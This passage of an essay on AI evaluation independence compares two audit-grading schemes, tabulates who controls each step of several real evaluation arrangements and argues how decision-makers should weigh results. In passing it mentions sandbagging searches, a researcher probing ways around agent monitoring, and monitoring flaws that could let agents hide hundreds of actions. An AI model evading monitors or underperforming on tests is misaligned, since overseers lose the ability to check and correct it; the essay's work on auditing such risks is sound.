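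Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore no longer argue that the lowest grade is the best predictor. They still use it as the overall grade, partly because it is easy to read and shows which part is weakest. They also concede that a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence have no common unit, so the lowest grade depends partly on where they set the boundaries between grades. They want auditors to publish all three grades, with the overall grade only as a summary.

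The rule makes most sense where a weakness lets a cheat remove every trace of a fault, as an editable log might. It makes less sense where a weakness only lowers the chance that a fault is reported, because an internal team that reports 60% of what it finds is still useful. A decision-maker could reasonably reject any claim that rests on evidence with a low grade, and discount the result if the grade for control is low.

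### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues base their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on how much an auditor can rule out. The levels apply to audits of whole companies as well as single models. The table shows how Brundage and colleagues judged readiness in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness | Can it detect deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
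| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; company statements about training | Private tests, limited attacks on safeguards, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done | No |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing, incidents and decisions | Reruns of some company tests, searches for sandbagging, checks that the tested model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 | It can catch selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
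| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | Mostly, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspections at short notice | Attested hardware, several separate teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 | Yes, apart from entirely new methods of evasion |

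The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain if companies followed these recommendations.

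At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself, but still assumes that the areas she sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving her. So even an AAL-2 audit is the wrong basis for a decision if the worry is that the company is lying. Brundage and colleagues add that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity shouldn't rely on AAL-3 either.

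### When the two schemes disagree

Suppose a regulator appoints and pays a laboratory to test one released model for three weeks. The laboratory uses only questions and answers, runs everything on attested hardware, and grades the answers with fixed rules. This audit scores 3 on all of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales. But it is only AAL-1, because it is short, covers one model, and provides almost no information about the rest of the company.

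Suppose the company hires an outside team for six months. The team reruns some of the company's tests, interviews staff and inspects records of computing use, which is roughly AAL-2. It reviews the transcripts using the same version of the company's model that it is auditing, with the same tools and hosting. The evaluation's second grade is therefore 0, and so is its overall grade.

Both rankings are defensible because they measure different things. The laboratory's result is hard to fake but covers little. The team covers much more of the company, but may share its model's blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit yields only "well-attested irrelevance". A customer who wants to know whether one test result is genuine should look mainly at their grades, while the assurance level is more useful to a regulator asking whether a company manages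 its risks properly.

The schemes agree more at their highest levels, since AAL-4 requires attested hardware and separate teams with no shared dependencies. Both also require payment by someone other than the audited company, Brundage and colleagues from AAL-3 upwards and Ghanem and Al-Bander for a 3 on control.

### Who controls each link

Neither scheme shows exactly where a company could have influenced a particular result. To find out, a decision-maker can ask who controlled each step from appointment to publication. The table shows this for a typical system card, OpenAI's November 2026 pilot and METR's work under Anthropic's embedded programme. "Not public" marks details missing from the published accounts.

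Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* provides many of the terms in the middle column. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

| Link | Developer's own system card | OpenAI's pilot | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment of evaluator | Developer | OpenAI chose four organisations; Transluce takes no payment | Anthropic chose METR, which uses its own money |
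| System and questions | Developer | OpenAI and each evaluator agree the scope; METR sets priorities within one training run | METR has wide access to internal systems, with fixed exclusions |
| Time and computing | Developer | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing | Not public |
| Records | Developer | OpenAI's systems; whether an outsider holds hashes is not public | Anthropic's systems; whether an outsider holds hashes is not public |
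| Grading | Developer, often with its own models | Evaluators, who partly review OpenAI's own tests | METR judges the evidence; its use of AI reviewers is not public |
| Selection of results | Developer; discarded runs are usually not public | Evaluators, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | METR |
| Publication | Developer | Evaluators, after redactions that may remove evidence | METR, after redactions in narrow categories |

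The developer controls every link in its own system card. Outside evaluators add the most independence at the later links, where they judge the evidence and write the conclusions. But in all three arrangements, the company's systems produce most of the records. Unless an outsider holds hashes of those records, the evidence gets a 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, which caps every arrangement's overall grade at 1.

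The assurance levels distinguish them better. A system card is a self-assessment and falls below AAL-1. OpenAI's pilot has features of AAL-1 and AAL-2, with narrow questions but access to unreleased models and training records. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2, though much depends on what METR manages to check. These placements are rough because neither programme has claimed a level.

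A reader could not tell from METR's name alone which terms applied, because METR has also worked under much tighter terms than those in the last column. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) says that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. A few months earlier, Anthropic had let a METR researcher look for ways around its monitoring of AI agents. METR (2026) says that Anthropic received the resulting 26-page report, and that only some of METR's own staff received a redacted version.

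### What an evaluation report should disclose

A reader can fill in such a table only if the evaluators disclose their terms. Staufer and colleagues propose an *audit card*, either as a separate document or as part of an existing report, with six headings:

- Who the auditors are, including their expertise and background.
- What they evaluated, for what purpose, and what would make the findings obsolete.
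- How they did it and what the scores mean.
- What access, computing power, time and money they had.
- How they were chosen and paid.
- Who reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections.

Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. For example, if they report that they tested the model for two weeks, they should also explain whether that was long enough and what they left out.

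Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports, and only 3 detailed how auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. Even those 3 mostly described people hired for comparison with the model, not the auditors. Seven reports specified the auditors' access and resources, and none specified what would make its findings obsolete. Only 2 of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for disclosure of access and resources.

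The newest of those reports dates from February 2025, and some evaluators have since become more open. METR put a note on its independence at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

An audit card can be false, because it contains only what the auditors and the company state. But it makes false statements easier to identify. If a card lists the release version as the one tested, evidence that the evaluators didn't test that version would prove a specific statement false.

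### Concluding no more than the evidence allows

The safest conclusion names the system, the period, the access and the test. In an example Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-1, auditors with API access found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A company could easily shorten this to "independent experts found the system safe", which omits the limits on time and access and presents a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

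A decision-maker should also check whether the evaluators were allowed to answer her question. For example, a favourable public report from Transluce would be no evidence about OpenAI's internal-only models, because the report has to leave them out. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the board could reach a conclusion that the public can't.

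Next she should list the company representations, the statements that the evaluator accepted without checking. For each one, she can ask whether the conclusion would still hold if it were false. For example, METR and Redwood Research had not checked OpenAI's fixes for the monitoring flaws they found in the summer. One of those flaws could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times. If the fix didn't work, a later monitoring report that found no misbehaviour would be much weaker evidence, so the fix is a good candidate for an independent check. A wrong job title on the company's organisation chart would probably not affect the conclusion, so nobody needs to verify the titles.

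The list also shows how much of the evaluation is the company's own account. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire as well as access to the model. A reader should give those answers less weight than METR's own measurements, although both appear under METR's name.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model would do ten times as much damage as delaying a safe one, release is the better choice only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

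In the hypothetical test from the start, that allows release after an honestly reported pass (5.3%), but not if companies report half of their failures as passes (13.6%). If *s* is the share of failures reported as passes, the break-even point is where

(40 + 160s) / (760 + 240s) = 1/11

which gives s = 0.21. The decision-maker doesn't need proof that the company was completely honest. She needs enough independent evidence to be confident that a company in its position would turn fewer than about a fifth of failures into passes.

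Independence matters less when the stakes are much higher or lower. If an unsafe release is 50 times as bad as a delay, the decision-maker would release the model only if the risk that it is unsafe is below about 2%. Even an honest pass doesn't lower the risk that far, so she needs a more accurate test. If an unsafe release is only three times as bad, the limit is 25%, and she would release even an untested model. A more independent evaluation is most useful when learning that the company had cheated would change the decision.

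When the stakes are high, the company should have to produce the evidence, because it holds most of what is needed and outsiders can't get it any other way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. Suppose Transluce asks for a set of transcripts and OpenAI declines because they contain customers' data. OpenAI could offer a version with the names removed, or let a third party confirm that the transcripts contain such data. If it offers nothing, a decision-maker should stop relying on any claim that those transcripts could have disproved.

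### What more independence costs

More independence can mean a longer wait, a greater risk of leaks and evaluators who know less about the system. Some improvements avoid most of these problems. A company can give an outsider the hash of a log without revealing anything useful about the contents. Using a different model as a judge also has few drawbacks, although sending secret transcripts to a competitor's service would leak them. The company could instead let the evaluator run a downloadable model on the company's machines.

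Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is a strong reason to let evaluators in during training, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion and joined OpenAI's pilot seven weeks later. But an evaluator inside the company sees more of its secrets and depends more on its goodwill. The extra access is worth these drawbacks if the question is about internal use of the model, but probably not if a customer only wants to know how often the released product gives wrong answers.

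The company's own experts often know best which tests to run, so excluding them would make the evaluation worse. They can design and run the tests as long as an outsider picks some to repeat, which Brundage and colleagues include at AAL-2. Suppose a company misreports ten of its 50 results. An evaluator who repeats ten at random has a 92% chance of including at least one misreported result. If the company picks the ten, it can choose only accurate results.

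Repeating only some tests also shortens the delay. Evaluators can prepare their tests on earlier checkpoints and then repeat the decisive ones on the release version. If the company's deadline leaves no time even for this, the decision-maker can allow a limited release and wait for the missing results before allowing a wider one. She should set the conditions for the wider release in advance, because a product is much harder to withdraw once customers depend on it.
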